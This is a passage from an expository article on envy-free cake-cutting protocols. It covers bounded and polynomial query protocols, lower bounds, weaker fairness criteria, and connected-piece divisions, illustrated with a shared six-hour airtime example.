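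Leads can be tiny because they come from differences in taste. If Bob barely prefers one piece, he trims only a sliver off it, and Ann's lead over whoever gets that piece is worth no more than the sliver. With more than three people, much more than the sliver can remain undivided. Gasarch (2026) writes in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that for every number $N$, some valuations make the Brams–Taylor protocol take at least $N$ cuts. Robertson and Webb found another finite protocol and Oleg Pikhurko found a third, but the number of cuts is unbounded in both. Gasarch recalls that in 1990 three researchers, himself included, thought no bounded protocol existed, and that two of them tried to prove it. They were about half of the people working on the problem.

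### A small lead is almost an indifference

*A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol* (Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016) showed that the three were wrong by giving the first envy-free protocol for any number of agents in which the maximum number of queries depends only on the number of agents.

Bounded protocols handle small leads by exchanging pieces. If Ann's lead is large compared with the remainder, a fixed number of repetitions turns it into a domination. If it is tiny, she values the two pieces almost equally, so a little extra cake makes her willing to swap. Such exchanges can give somebody a large lead elsewhere. In both cases the number of steps no longer depends on the size of the lead.

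The exchanges can conflict, however. Ye and Bai describe a case in which one exchange requires that Alice get a certain piece and another requires that Bob get it. Aziz and Mackenzie avoided such conflicts by making an enormous number of partial divisions, so that each exchange could use a different one. Their limit on the number of queries is a tower of six $n$'s:

$$n^{n^{n^{n^{n^{n}}}}}.$$

For three agents, a tower of only four 3s already has about 3.6 trillion digits.

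The protocol needs fewer queries if the agents are willing to leave some cake undivided. Aziz and Mackenzie showed that at most $n^3(n^2)^n$ queries produce a partial division that is both envy-free and proportional. Running Core $n$ times is enough, with each run dividing what the previous one left over and each agent serving as the cutter once. When an agent is the cutter, she gets a full $1/n$ of all the cake still undivided. In every other run she envies nobody, so she gets at least $1/n$ of the cake handed out in that run. Her total is therefore at least $1/n$ of the whole cake.

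In 2023 Georgy Sokolov modified the protocol and lowered the limit to $n^{8n^2(1+o(1))}$, where $o(1)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. In September 2026 Ye and Bai reduced it to $n^{O(1)}2^n$, which is a single exponential. They make only polynomially many partial divisions and discard in advance those that could cause conflicts. If only a few divisions can serve an exchange, they give up that exchange and deal with the pair of agents in another way. Each remaining exchange then has enough suitable divisions to get one of its own. For ten agents, Sokolov's main term is $10^{800}$, while Ye and Bai's exponential term is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, multiplied by a polynomial factor.

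Few people understood the 2016 protocol. In *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, Psomas (2026) admits to not understanding it either, and notes that an earlier version contained an error. Bechler and Bitikofer found a counterexample with five agents, and Aziz and Mackenzie changed the faulty step in their August 2017 revision. Psomas therefore looked for a protocol that could be taught in a single lecture. The resulting protocol uses $2^{O(n \log n)}$ queries, more than Ye and Bai's, but its description and proof take only a few pages. Language models drafted all the proofs, and Psomas rejected several as too complicated, including some for faster protocols.

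### Cutting, trimming and leaving

In November 2026 Aziz published the first deterministic protocol with a polynomial number of queries. It keeps an envy-free division of part of the cake and repeats the following round:

1. One agent, the cutter, cuts the remainder into $n$ pieces that she values equally. After trimming, each agent gets the end part of a different piece, and nobody envies anybody.
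2. If everyone outside some group dominates everyone inside it, the outsiders leave with their shares and the group divides what remains.
3. Otherwise, some agents may exchange the pieces they have just received, so that somebody gets a lead over a person she does not yet dominate. This can cause a little envy.
4. A repair step gives out most of the remainder, removes the envy and turns the new lead into a domination.

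The trimming in step 1 generalises what Bob does in the Selfridge–Conway procedure. At least one piece stays whole. Every trimmed piece must have a witness, an agent who values it exactly as much as her own piece, and the chain of witnesses must lead back to a whole piece. These conditions rule out giving everyone an empty piece, which would be envy-free but useless.

On the six hours of airtime, Ann again cuts at 2 and 4, and both Bob and Carol want the middle block most. Trimming removes its first half hour. Bob then values what is left at 6, as much as the last block, so he can take the last block and be the witness. The pieces and the remainder have these values:

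| | Ann's piece, 0–2 | Carol's piece, 2.5–4 | Bob's piece, 4–6 | Remainder, 2–2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Bob | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Carol | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Bob's lead over Ann is 3, exactly what the remainder is worth to him. Carol's lead over Ann is 6, and she values the remainder at only 2. Both dominate Ann, so she can have the entire half hour. The protocol ends after one trim, with Ann's share worth 7.5 to her, Bob's 6 to him and Carol's 8 to her. This happens to be the best envy-free division into single blocks.

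Ann was a dominated group of one, but larger groups can finish alone in the same way. Suppose every agent outside a group $G$ dominates every agent in it. Let $A_i$ be what agent $i$ holds, $U$ the remainder, and $B_j$ the part of $U$ that a member $j$ eventually gets. For every outsider $i$,

$$v_i(A_i) \;\ge\; v_i(A_j) + v_i(U) \;\ge\; v_i(A_j) + v_i(B_j),$$

so no outsider will envy a member, however the group divides $U$. The members did not envy the outsiders before and can only gain. If they divide $U$ among themselves without envy, they don't envy each other either, because values are additive. The problem is therefore the same as before but with fewer people, and when only two are left, cut-and-choose completes it.

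### Turning a useless lead into a useful one

The cutter's lead over at least one other agent is always worth, to her, at least $1/(n-1)$ of the new remainder, which is everything that the trimming removed. She values the whole piece at an $n$-th of what she cut up, and no other piece at more. She envies nobody, so her own piece is also worth exactly an $n$-th to her. Her $n-1$ leads over the other agents therefore add up to her value of the new remainder, and the largest lead is at least their average.

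But she may already dominate the agent over whom she has this lead. Suppose Ann dominates Carol from an earlier round, nobody dominates anyone else, and nobody has any lead apart from Ann's over Carol. The remainder consists of three blocks, with values adapted from an example by Aziz:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bob | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Carol | 3 | 3 | 12 |

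Value is spread evenly within each block. Trimming leaves blocks 1 and 2 whole and only the last quarter of block 3. If Ann takes block 1, Bob takes block 2 and Carol takes what is left of block 3, Ann's new lead of 4.5 is again over Carol, so it is wasted.

But Bob and Carol value each of the three pieces at 3. If they swap the pieces they have just received, neither loses anything, and Ann has a lead of 4.5 over Bob. The undivided part of block 3 is worth exactly 4.5 to her, so she dominates Bob as well. She still dominates Carol, because Carol keeps her older share and Ann values Carol's new piece the same as her own. Bob and Carol can now divide the rest by cut-and-choose.

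Usually agents are only nearly indifferent, so exchanges create a little envy. The new lead must be much larger than this envy, or repairing the envy would use it up. Aziz requires a lead of about $K = 4n^2$ times the permitted envy, and shows that such a lead always exists when there is no dominated group.

In that case, a chain of agents connects the cutter to the holder $h$ over whom she has her large lead, and no agent in the chain dominates the next. If any agent already has a substantial lead over someone she does not dominate, the protocol uses that lead without any exchange. Otherwise, each agent would lose almost nothing by taking the new piece of anyone she does not dominate.

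Each agent in the chain prefers her own new piece to $h$'s by some amount, which is large for the cutter and zero for $h$, at the other end. We set each agent's threshold $K$ times lower than the previous agent's. The cutter is above her threshold and $h$ is below his, so somewhere in the chain an agent $a$ who is above her threshold is next to an agent $b$ who is not above his. If $b$ takes $h$'s piece, $b$ loses little, and $a$ gets a lead over $b$ about $K$ times larger than that loss. The displaced pieces then move around a closed loop of agents, each of whom takes a piece she likes almost as much as her own.

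If the thresholds fell more slowly, the drop from one to the next could be too small to produce a useful lead. But multiplying by $K$ at every step makes the permitted envy very small by the end of a long chain. With three agents, it can be about one part in 1.7 million of the remainder.

### Removing the envy without cutting old shares

Another trim could remove this envy, but it might cut into shares that the agents already hold. That would return cake to the remainder, and existing dominations depend on the remainder never growing. Aziz illustrates the problem with three shares and a remainder that each agent values at 72:

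| | Ann's share | Bob's share | Carol's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Bob | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Carol | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Carol envies Bob by 1. If everyone received a third of the remainder and Bob's share were then trimmed from the front until Carol no longer envied it, he would have to return a fifth of what he already held.

The repair step therefore places small extra pieces, called buffers, in front of each share. It divides the remainder into six buffers worth 2 each and three large pieces worth 20 each, then adds two buffers to the front of every share and one large piece to the end. All three shares gain 24, so Carol still envies Bob by 1. Trimming half a buffer from the front of Bob's share removes her envy and leaves his original share intact. Only that half buffer, worth 1 of the remainder's 72, is still undivided.

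With $n$ agents, each share gets $n-1$ buffers, and a counting argument shows that a trim never cuts through all of them. Suppose a trim did cut through all the buffers of some share. At least one other share stays whole and keeps all its buffers. Each share has $n+1$ possible outcomes, from being cut itself to keeping all $n-1$ buffers. Since there are only $n$ shares and both extremes occur, at least one outcome in between is missing, so the shares split into a low group and a high group with a gap between them.

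Every agent who brought a high share strictly prefers it to every low share, because one extra buffer outweighs any small envy she started with. Therefore only the agents who brought the low shares can like a low share best, and there is one such agent for each low share. But the witness condition requires more agents than that, because it needs an outside witness where the chain of ties enters the low group, in addition to the holders of the low shares. This is a contradiction, so the buffers are always sufficient.

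The agents only have to agree approximately on what the buffers and large pieces are worth. The work needed to reach this agreement grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, which matters because the permitted envy can be exponentially small. In Psomas's protocol, the work needed for repair grows in proportion to the precision itself.

Agent $a$ still has her lead after these steps. The amounts below are by her own valuation, in units of the envy that step 3 permits. Her lead is at least $4n^2-1$ before the repair, unequal additions can reduce it by at most $2n$, and the new remainder is worth at most $2n^2$ to her. With three agents, these figures are 35, 6 and 18. She still leads by at least 29, which is more than the remainder is worth to her, so she has a new domination.

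### Why the rounds run out

A trim in the repair step may also give agents each other's shares, but this does not undo earlier progress. If Ann dominates Bob and his share passes to Dave, she then dominates Dave. She envies nobody after the repair, so she values her new share at least as highly as whatever her old share has become. The share Dave received grew only by cake from the remainder, and her old lead over that share was large enough to cover the whole remainder.

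Each round that reaches the repair step thus adds at least one pair in which one agent dominates another, and the number of such pairs never falls. There are fewer than $n^2$ ordered pairs of different agents, so a dominated group must appear within that many rounds. The same count continues after some agents leave, so the entire protocol makes at most $n^2$ repairs.

Earlier protocols were slow because finding the right trim took so long. Psomas's protocol tries every order of the agents with every order of the pieces, up to $(n!)^2$ attempts, or 14,400 for five agents. If the referee knew in advance which agent would hold which piece, he could find the cuts quickly. He would start with whole pieces, shorten any piece whose holder another agent would envy, and repeat until nothing changed.

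Aziz considers at once all $n!$ ways of matching agents with pieces. For each matching, the referee keeps an estimate of what every agent's final piece will be worth to her. He asks the same questions for all matchings, rounding the points to a shared grid, so the number of queries does not depend on the number of matchings. After $4n$ rounds, he takes the median of the estimates for each agent. Aziz proves that the median never exceeds the true value, and gives a test that either confirms the medians or identifies an agent whose median is too low.

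A correct matching never gives an estimate below the true value. If the test identifies Bob, the referee can therefore discard every matching whose estimate for Bob is no higher than the median. This removes at least half of the matchings, so with ten agents and 3,628,800 matchings, at most 22 passes are needed.

One trim takes on the order of $n^5 \log n$ queries. With on the order of $n^2$ rounds, the whole protocol takes

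$$O(n^2) \cdot O(n^5 \log n) = O(n^7 \log n)$$

queries. Aziz also had this result checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. A variant that groups together the rounds with the same cutter needs only $O(n)$ trims and therefore $O(n^6 \log n)$ queries. Only the queries are polynomial in number, since the referee's own calculations still run through all $n!$ matchings.

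### Random choices and a faster protocol

A few weeks before Aziz's result, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*, had reached a polynomial number of queries with a randomized protocol. It chooses random points on the cake and uses them to estimate what pieces are worth to each agent. It compensates agents for small disadvantages with extra cake, checks every result exactly, and tries again with new points if the check fails. The final division is therefore always envy-free, and only the number of attempts is random. The protocol needs $\tilde{O}(n^{30})$ queries on average, where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The average is over the random points, so the bound holds for every set of valuations.

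In November, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi lowered the average to $O(n^{12}\log n)$ (*The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division*, 2026). Aziz says that Mackenzie and Suzuki reported an improvement to $\tilde{O}(n^5)$ the same month.

By early December, *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2026) had superseded these results. It gives a deterministic protocol with $O(n^3)$ queries and proves that no deterministic protocol can improve on that order. Eleven researchers, including Aziz, Mackenzie, Procaccia and Psomas, contributed the result. Gasarch reports that they used OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, deliberately named no human authors, and plan to write their own, clearer version.

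The new protocol still relies on domination. There are $n^2$ ways to pair an agent with a share that she might envy. The protocol settles each of these comparisons permanently, using $O(n)$ queries on average, or $O(n^3)$ queries in total.

### Every pair has to be checked

In 2009, Procaccia gave the first proof that envy-freeness requires more queries than proportionality, showing that it needs at least on the order of $n^2$. Mehra and Psomas explain the idea using active intervals. An interval is active for an agent if the referee knows its value to her but nothing about how that value is spread inside it.

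If an opponent answers every question as if all agents valued the cake evenly, an envy-free division must give everyone exactly $1/n$ of the cake's length. Suppose an interval active for Ann lies partly in Bob's share and partly in somebody else's. The opponent can still decide that all of the interval's value to Ann lies in Bob's part. Bob's share would then be worth more than $1/n$ to her and her own at most $1/n$, so she would envy him.

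To rule this out, the referee has to know Ann's value for every share, her own included, and the same goes for every other agent. Each agent's cake must therefore consist of at least $n$ active intervals. It starts as one interval, and a query creates at most two new boundaries, so the referee needs at least $(n-1)/2$ queries per agent, or

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

in all. For 64 agents that is 2,016, whereas Even and Paz's method finds a proportional division with 384.

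Farhadi and Hajiaghayi proved the same bound for protocols that use randomness. They begin with agents who value the cake evenly, choose one at random, and concentrate a little of her value in a narrow spot without changing the total value she gives the surrounding stretch. The stretch is slightly longer than $1/n$ of the cake, so no share of length $1/n$ can contain all of it. Whoever gets the spot therefore has a share worth more than $1/n$ to the chosen agent, and she envies that person unless she got the spot herself.

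The referee can detect the change only by asking the right agent a question with an endpoint in the right stretch. A single query does this with probability about $2/n^2$. A protocol that always succeeds must detect the change with probability at least $1-1/n$, so it needs at least about $n(n-1)/2$ queries on average.

Ye's lower bound of order $n^3$ for deterministic protocols is stronger. Ye divides the agents into groups and hides a digit for each group in tiny transfers of value. A protocol needs on the order of $n^2$ queries on each group to find its digit. The bound applies even if all the agents value the cake almost evenly, and even if shares may consist of any number of separate pieces.

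Proportionality takes on the order of $n \log n$ queries and envy-freeness $n^3$, so envy-freeness requires more queries, but only by a polynomial factor. The exact order is still unknown for envy-free protocols that make random choices. It is at least $n^2$, and at most $n^3$ because such a protocol can always use the deterministic method.

### Slightly less and slightly more than envy-freeness

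Mehra and Psomas defined two scales of criteria that begin at proportionality and become stricter. Both concern what a group of agents holds together, as each of its members values it. Let $s$ be the size of the group, and set everyone's value for the whole cake at 1. The two conditions are as follows:

| Criterion | What a group of $s$ agents must hold, by each member's valuation |
|---|---|
| Complement harmonically bounded (CHB) | at least $\dfrac{1}{n-s+1}$ |
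| Complement linearly bounded (CLB) | at least $\dfrac{s}{n}$ |

A division is CHB-$k$ or CLB-$k$ if it meets the respective condition for all groups of up to $k$ agents. For groups of one, both conditions are equivalent to proportionality. CHB treats a larger group as a single agent, who must have at least an equal part. CLB requires the group to have a full fair share for every member.

Every envy-free division is CHB-$n$. If Ann belongs to a group of $s$ people and envies nobody, she values each share outside the group at no more than her own, and so at no more than the group's combined shares. She therefore values the group's combined shares at no less than $1/(n-s+1)$ of the total. The converse is false, as the Dubins–Spanier division of the airtime shows. With three people and a total of 18, CHB requires that each person value her own share at 6 or more and any pair of shares that includes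 it at 9 or more. Ann valued her own share at 6, Carol's at 9 and the third at 3, so she met both requirements but envied Carol.

Mehra and Psomas found a protocol for CHB-$n$ with $O(n^4)$ queries. It first cuts out $n$ pieces that all agents value almost equally, each a little smaller than a fair share, and sets the rest of the cake aside. Each agent then marks how much of the rest she would need to add to her favourite available piece to reach $1/n$. The agent with the leftmost mark takes that piece and the part she marked, then leaves, as in last diminisher, and the others continue. Because the pieces are nearly equal, nobody values another share at less than half of a fair share, which is enough for CHB.

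In 2025, when this result was published, CHB seemed to require far fewer queries than envy-freeness. The $O(n^3)$ protocol for envy-free division now also produces a CHB-$n$ division, with fewer queries than before. The 2025 paper also proves that even CHB-2 requires at least on the order of $n^2$ queries, so accepting this weaker criterion can reduce the number of queries by at most a factor of order $n$.

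CLB is harder to satisfy. For the airtime, CLB-2 requires that Ann value any pair of shares including her own at 12 or more. In the Selfridge–Conway division, she valued the final shares of Ann, Bob and Carol at 7, 4 and 7, so her own share and Bob's are together worth 11 to her, just short of the 12 required. When $k \ge \lceil n/2 \rceil$, every CLB-$k$ division is envy-free. Mehra and Psomas proved that no bounded protocol can guarantee even CLB-2.

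The case of four agents shows why. Suppose Ann and Carol each have a double with the same valuation. Under CLB-2, Ann and Carol together must hold at least half of the cake by each one's measure, and so must their doubles. Since the two pairs' shares make up the whole cake, Ann and Carol must both value each share at exactly half. A protocol for CLB-2 would therefore produce exact halves for two people, which no discrete protocol can guarantee. If a small error is acceptable, a bounded protocol exists for the whole CLB scale.

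Farhadi and Hajiaghayi found that the number of queries needed also has no upper limit if some agents may dislike parts of the cake that others like. For three or more agents, no protocol can then find an envy-free division within any fixed average number of queries, even if it can make random choices and only has to succeed one time in a hundred. Large positive and negative values can cancel out in the agents' answers, so an adversary who chooses those values can hide a stretch that every envy-free division must split for any number of queries.

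## Can each person get a single piece and still feel no envy?

With three or more people, every discrete procedure so far that guarantees envy-freeness can leave somebody with a scattered share. On the six hours of airtime, however, two cuts are enough. If they fall at 2.5 and 4, Ann can take the left block, Carol the middle one and Bob the right one:

| | Left, 0–2.5 (Ann) | Middle, 2.5–4 (Carol) | Right, 4–6 (Bob) |
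|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Bob | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Carol | 4 | 8 | 6 |

For any number of people, there is a way to divide the cake so that each person gets a single piece and nobody prefers someone else's. But with three or more people, no protocol can guarantee finding such a division with a finite number of questions.

### A triangle of possible cuts

Dubins and Spanier had shown that envy-free divisions exist, but the shares in their proof may be extremely scattered. Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall each proved in 1980 that there is always an envy-free division in which each person gets a single block. Su's *Rental Harmony* (1999) presents a more elementary argument by Forest Simmons, which needs only two assumptions. The first is that nobody prefers an empty piece to one with some cake. The second is that preferences have no jumps, so if someone likes a block best throughout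 a series of divisions, it is still among her favourites in the division that the series approaches.

For three people, a division consists of two cuts, with the first at or before the second. All such pairs of cuts form a triangle. At each corner one block is the whole cake, and along each side one block is empty.

Suppose the cuts may fall only at 0, 2, 4 and 6. That leaves ten possible divisions. Each gets an owner, who says which block she or he would take:

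| | Second cut at 0 | Second cut at 2 | Second cut at 4 | Second cut at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cut at 0 | Bob: right | Ann: right | Carol: middle | Bob: middle |
| First cut at 2 | | Carol: right | Bob: middle | Ann: middle |
| First cut at 4 | | | Ann: left | Carol: left |
| First cut at 6 | | | | Bob: left |

Lines between neighbouring entries, drawn across, down and diagonally down to the right, split this triangle into nine small ones. The owners alternate so that each small triangle has one corner belonging to each of the three people. Nobody chooses the left block in the top row, the right block in the last column or the middle block along the sloping side, because those blocks are empty there.

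By Sperner's lemma (1928), any labelling with this pattern has an odd number of small triangles that carry all three labels. This labelling has one such triangle. Its corners are the cuts at 2 and 2, where Carol takes the right block; at 2 and 4, where Bob takes the middle block; and at 4 and 4, where Ann takes the left block.

We can prove the lemma by treating each small triangle as a room. An edge is a door if one end is labelled "left" and the other "middle". The only doors to the outside are in the last column. Its labels begin with "middle" at the top corner and end with "left" at the bottom, so they change an odd number of times, and each change is an outside door. A room with a door has no other door if its third label is "right", and exactly one other if its third label is "left" or "middle".

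Someone who enters from outside therefore keeps walking, without visiting any room twice, until she reaches a room with all three labels or leaves the house. Each walk that leaves the house uses two outside doors. Since the number of outside doors is odd, at least one walk must end in a room with all three labels. Any such rooms that cannot be reached from outside are linked in pairs by other walks, so the total number of rooms with all three labels is odd. In the table, the walk enters between Ann's "middle" and Carol's "left" in the last column and ends in the third room.

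### From three divisions to one

The lemma gives three similar divisions, one for each person, in which each person wants a different block. A finer grid brings the divisions closer together. With half-hour steps, for instance, Ann wants the left block when the cuts are at 2.5 and 4, Bob wants the middle block when they are at 2 and 4, and Carol wants the right block when they are at 2 and 3.5.

As the grid gets finer, some sequence of these triangles shrinks to a single point. Three people can choose three different blocks in only six ways, so at least one of those ways occurs infinitely often in the sequence. Because preferences change continuously as the cuts move, everyone still likes her chosen block best at the limit, so that division is envy-free. If Ann keeps choosing the left block, Bob the middle and Carol the right, the only possible limit has cuts at 2.25 and 3.75, the same as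 in the earlier divide-and-conquer example.

For more people, the same argument works with a tetrahedron or its higher-dimensional counterpart in place of the triangle. McGinnis and Zerbib (2024), in *Using the KKM theorem*, explain that Sperner's lemma is equivalent to a theorem that Knaster, of the last diminisher procedure, published with two colleagues in 1929. David Gale's extension of that theorem leads directly to an envy-free division. For each person and each block, there is a set of divisions in which that person likes that block best. Gale's extension guarantees a division that belongs to one such set for every person, with a different block for each.

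None of this requires values to be additive. Stromquist's theorem, in *How to Cut a Cake Fairly* (1980), holds even if a block's value depends on where all the other cuts fall, so it covers the television station for which an unbroken hour is worth more than its two halves. Segal-Halevi (2017) proved that three people can also divide a cake in this way if they dislike parts of it, such as a burnt edge.

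### A sword and three knives

For three people, Stromquist also gave a moving-knife procedure that finds an envy-free division into single blocks:

1. A referee moves a sword slowly from left to right over the cake.
2. Each person holds a knife over the point that splits the cake to the right of the sword into two parts of equal value to her, and adjusts it as the sword moves.
3. When somebody calls out, the referee cuts at the sword and at the middle one of the three knives.
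4. The caller takes the left piece. Of the other two people, the one whose knife is nearer the sword takes the centre piece, and the other takes the right piece.

An honest person calls as soon as she values the left piece as highly as the better of the other two. We assume that everyone places some value on every stretch of cake, so the knives move without jumps. Someone must call eventually, because the left piece grows until it is almost the whole cake.

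The caller envies nobody, since no piece is worth more to her than the left one. The other two did not call earlier, so neither values the left piece above the better of the remaining pieces. Neither of them envies anybody, because each gets the remaining piece she prefers. A person whose knife is to the left of the second cut values the centre piece at more than half of what lies to the right of the sword, so she prefers it to the right piece. A person whose knife is to the right of the cut prefers the right piece. A person whose knife made the cut values the two equally and accepts either.

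In the airtime example, the knives start at 3 for Ann and Bob and at 3.5 for Carol. When the sword reaches 2.25, Bob's and Carol's knives are both at 3.75 and Ann's is at 4.125. Ann now values the left piece at 6.75, the same as the right piece, which she would get if she stayed silent. She calls, and the cuts fall at 2.25 and 3.75, the same cuts that the small triangles give in the limit.

In 2004, Julius Barbanel and Steven Brams published a procedure with only two knives. Ann divides the cake at 2 and 4, into three parts she values equally. If Bob and Carol wanted different parts, everyone could take a favourite immediately. But both want the middle one, so Ann moves the knives towards each other, keeping the outer pieces equal by her measure. As soon as Bob or Carol likes an outer piece as much as the middle one, that person takes the outer piece. The other takes the middle piece, and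 Ann gets the remaining outer piece. She envies nobody, because she values the outer pieces equally and the middle one has shrunk. Here, too, the knives stop at 2.25 and 3.75.

### Why no finite protocol is enough

In 2008, Stromquist proved that no finite protocol can guarantee an envy-free division among three or more people if each person must get a single connected piece. The theorem covers protocols with no limit on the number of questions, as long as they always stop. It holds even if everyone reveals how much they value the cake to the left of every mark.

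On the airtime, a protocol has some leeway. If the first cut is at 2.5, the second can fall anywhere from 3⅚ to 4 without causing envy. Stromquist constructed valuations that leave no leeway at all. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol instead valued the six hours as follows, with value spread evenly within each block:

| | 0–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Bob | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
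| Carol | 6.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

With cuts at 2 and 4, the blocks can go to Ann, Bob and Carol in that order, or to Carol, Ann and Bob. Each person then has 6.5 and envies nobody. Any other pair of cuts creates envy:

- If the middle block grows at one end or both, without shrinking at either, Ann and Bob both insist on it.
- If it shrinks at one end or both, without growing at either, nobody accepts it, because everyone values one of the outer blocks at 6.5 or more.
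- If both cuts move to the right, Ann and Carol prefer the left block to the right one, so Bob has to take the right one. But whenever he would accept it, Ann and Carol both insist on the left block, and nobody takes the middle one. The same happens in mirror image if both cuts move to the left.

The case where both cuts move to the right needs a short calculation. Let $S$ be the stretch that the left block gains and $T$ the stretch that the right block loses. Bob accepts the right block only if

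$$6.5 - v_B(T) \;\ge\; 6.5 - v_B(S) + v_B(T), \quad \text{that is,} \quad v_B(S) \ge 2\,v_B(T).$$

All the values per hour in the table are between 2.5 and 3.25, so they differ by less than a factor of two. $S$ must therefore be longer than $T$, and Ann must value it at more than half of what $T$ is worth to her. This gives

$$6.5 + v_A(S) \;>\; 6.5 - v_A(S) + v_A(T),$$

so she prefers the left block to the middle one. Carol does so by a wider margin.

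A successful protocol would therefore have to mark the points 2 and 4 exactly. An opponent who makes up the valuations as the protocol runs can prevent this. Suppose a question leads Ann to mark the point 2. The opponent keeps her valuation unchanged, so her answer stands, but slightly changes Bob's and Carol's valuations near 2 and 4, where nobody has made a mark before. He can make the repeated value in the table 6.51 instead of 6.5. By Ann's valuation, the cuts must then fall at about 2.003 and 4.008. All earlier answers remain true, but Ann's mark at 2 is now useless.

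The opponent can keep making smaller and smaller changes to the valuations forever. The valuations then approach limits, and the protocol never marks the cuts that those limits require. Stromquist compares the task to guessing an arbitrary real number when the only answers are "too high" and "too low". Random choices don't help, and similar valuations exist for every larger number of people.

The theorem applies only if the agents must divide the whole cake. Ye and Bai note that if some cake may be left over, bounded protocols can give everyone a connected piece of positive value without envy. With three people, each piece can be worth a third of the whole cake to its owner.

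### Allowing a little envy

A finite protocol can succeed if the agents tolerate a small amount of envy. Set everyone's value for the whole cake at 1. In an $\varepsilon$-envy-free division, nobody's envy of another share exceeds $\varepsilon$:

$$v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pair of agents } i, j.$$

Simmons's argument provides a method. A referee picks a fine grid and questions only the owners of the points along the walk from room to room. Dividing the six hours into one-minute steps gives 129,600 rooms, but the walk may pass through far fewer.

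For three agents, repeated halving is a faster way to imitate Barbanel and Brams's knives. The referee looks for the distance that Ann's knives must move inwards from 2 and 4. He tries half an hour, where Bob no longer wants the middle piece, and then a quarter of an hour, where Bob is exactly indifferent. The search rarely hits the exact point, but every step halves the error, so the number of queries is of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Brânzei and Nisan, who found this method, also proved that no deterministic protocol for three or more agents can improve on that order.

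Alexandros Hollender and Aviad Rubinstein extended fast approximation to four agents, using on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. One agent first cuts the cake into four pieces that she values equally. Their method then moves the cuts so that she always has two or three equally good favourite pieces and the other agents' preferences always fit one of two patterns. They asked whether a number of queries polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is also enough for five agents.

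### Five agents, and then seven

Two teams independently answered yes in November 2026. In *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents*, Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues (2026) replaced the initial equal division with a different idea, which is easiest to see with three agents.

With the second cut fixed at some point $m$, each agent marks the midpoint, by her own measure, of the cake to the left of $m$. The first cut goes at the middle mark and divides that cake into two pieces. The agent with the leftmost mark prefers the first piece, the agent with the rightmost mark prefers the second, and the agent with the middle mark accepts either. So whichever agent leaves, the other two can share these pieces without envying each other.

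Now let $m$ move from left to right. At the start, everyone prefers the piece to the right of $m$, and at the end nobody does. At some moment in between, everyone is content with one of the two left-hand pieces, but somebody likes the right-hand piece equally well. That person takes it, and the other two take one left-hand piece each.

In the airtime example, this happens at $m=4$. The midpoints of the first four hours are 2 for Ann, 2.5 for Bob and 3 for Carol, so the first cut falls at 2.5. Bob values all three pieces at 6 and takes the last one. Ann takes the first and Carol takes the second. This is the division given at the start of this section.

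This proof uses only the fact that a continuously changing quantity passes through every value in between, so a referee can imitate it with one binary search inside another. With five agents, one piece grows from each end of the cake and one from each side of $m$. The four pieces grow together so that any four agents could share them without envy, until the gap on one side of $m$ closes. As $m$ moves, some agent eventually likes the gap on the right as much as the best other piece. That gap cannot be empty, so the left gap must be, and the cake is divided into exactly five pieces. The method takes on the order of $\log^3(1/\varepsilon)$ queries and does not need additivity. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found the algorithm with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two days and then spent several weeks simplifying it.

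Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, needed only $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ for additive valuations. They also improved the bound for four agents and proved that seven agents face a much harder problem. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude developed their proofs, and a Lean check confirmed the deterministic query bounds. For a fixed number of agents, the orders of growth are now as follows:

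| Agents | Enough queries | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, with no envy at all | |
| 3 or 4 | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| 5 | $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| 6 | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| 7 or more | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ |

To prove the bound for seven agents, Mackenzie and Suzuki hide a long path in the agents' valuations. Any division with little enough envy shows where the path ends, but each answer shows only a few steps of it. The same bound applies to protocols that make random choices and succeed two times in three. Making the permitted envy a thousand times smaller makes the lower bound for seven agents ten times larger, while for three agents it adds only about ten rounds of halving.

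The case of six agents remains open. Mackenzie and Suzuki also used AI models to search for a solution there, without success.

These bounds apply when a referee learns people's values only through queries. If he knows the whole table of values, he can find an exact envy-free division of the airtime by trying every choice of hours for the two cuts and every order of the three people. In each case the conditions for no envy are linear inequalities, which are easy to solve. Mackenzie and Suzuki cite an algorithm of this kind for any fixed number of agents whose values are constant within listed stretches.

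Computing a good division also becomes difficult when the number of people can grow. The best general guarantee cited for a polynomial-time method allows envy of slightly more than a quarter of the cake, which among ten people is more than two fair shares.

### The choice that remains

People who insist on single blocks can get exact proportionality with Even and Paz's method, which takes only on the order of $n \log n$ queries. If they also want a finite protocol that rules out all envy, they have to accept scattered shares, for which the protocol by Ye and ten other researchers needs $O(n^3)$ queries. Groups of up to five can instead keep single blocks and reduce the envy to a few seconds of airtime with relatively few queries. For groups of seven or more, every further gain in precision can require many more queries.

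## What changes when the cake is a plot of land?

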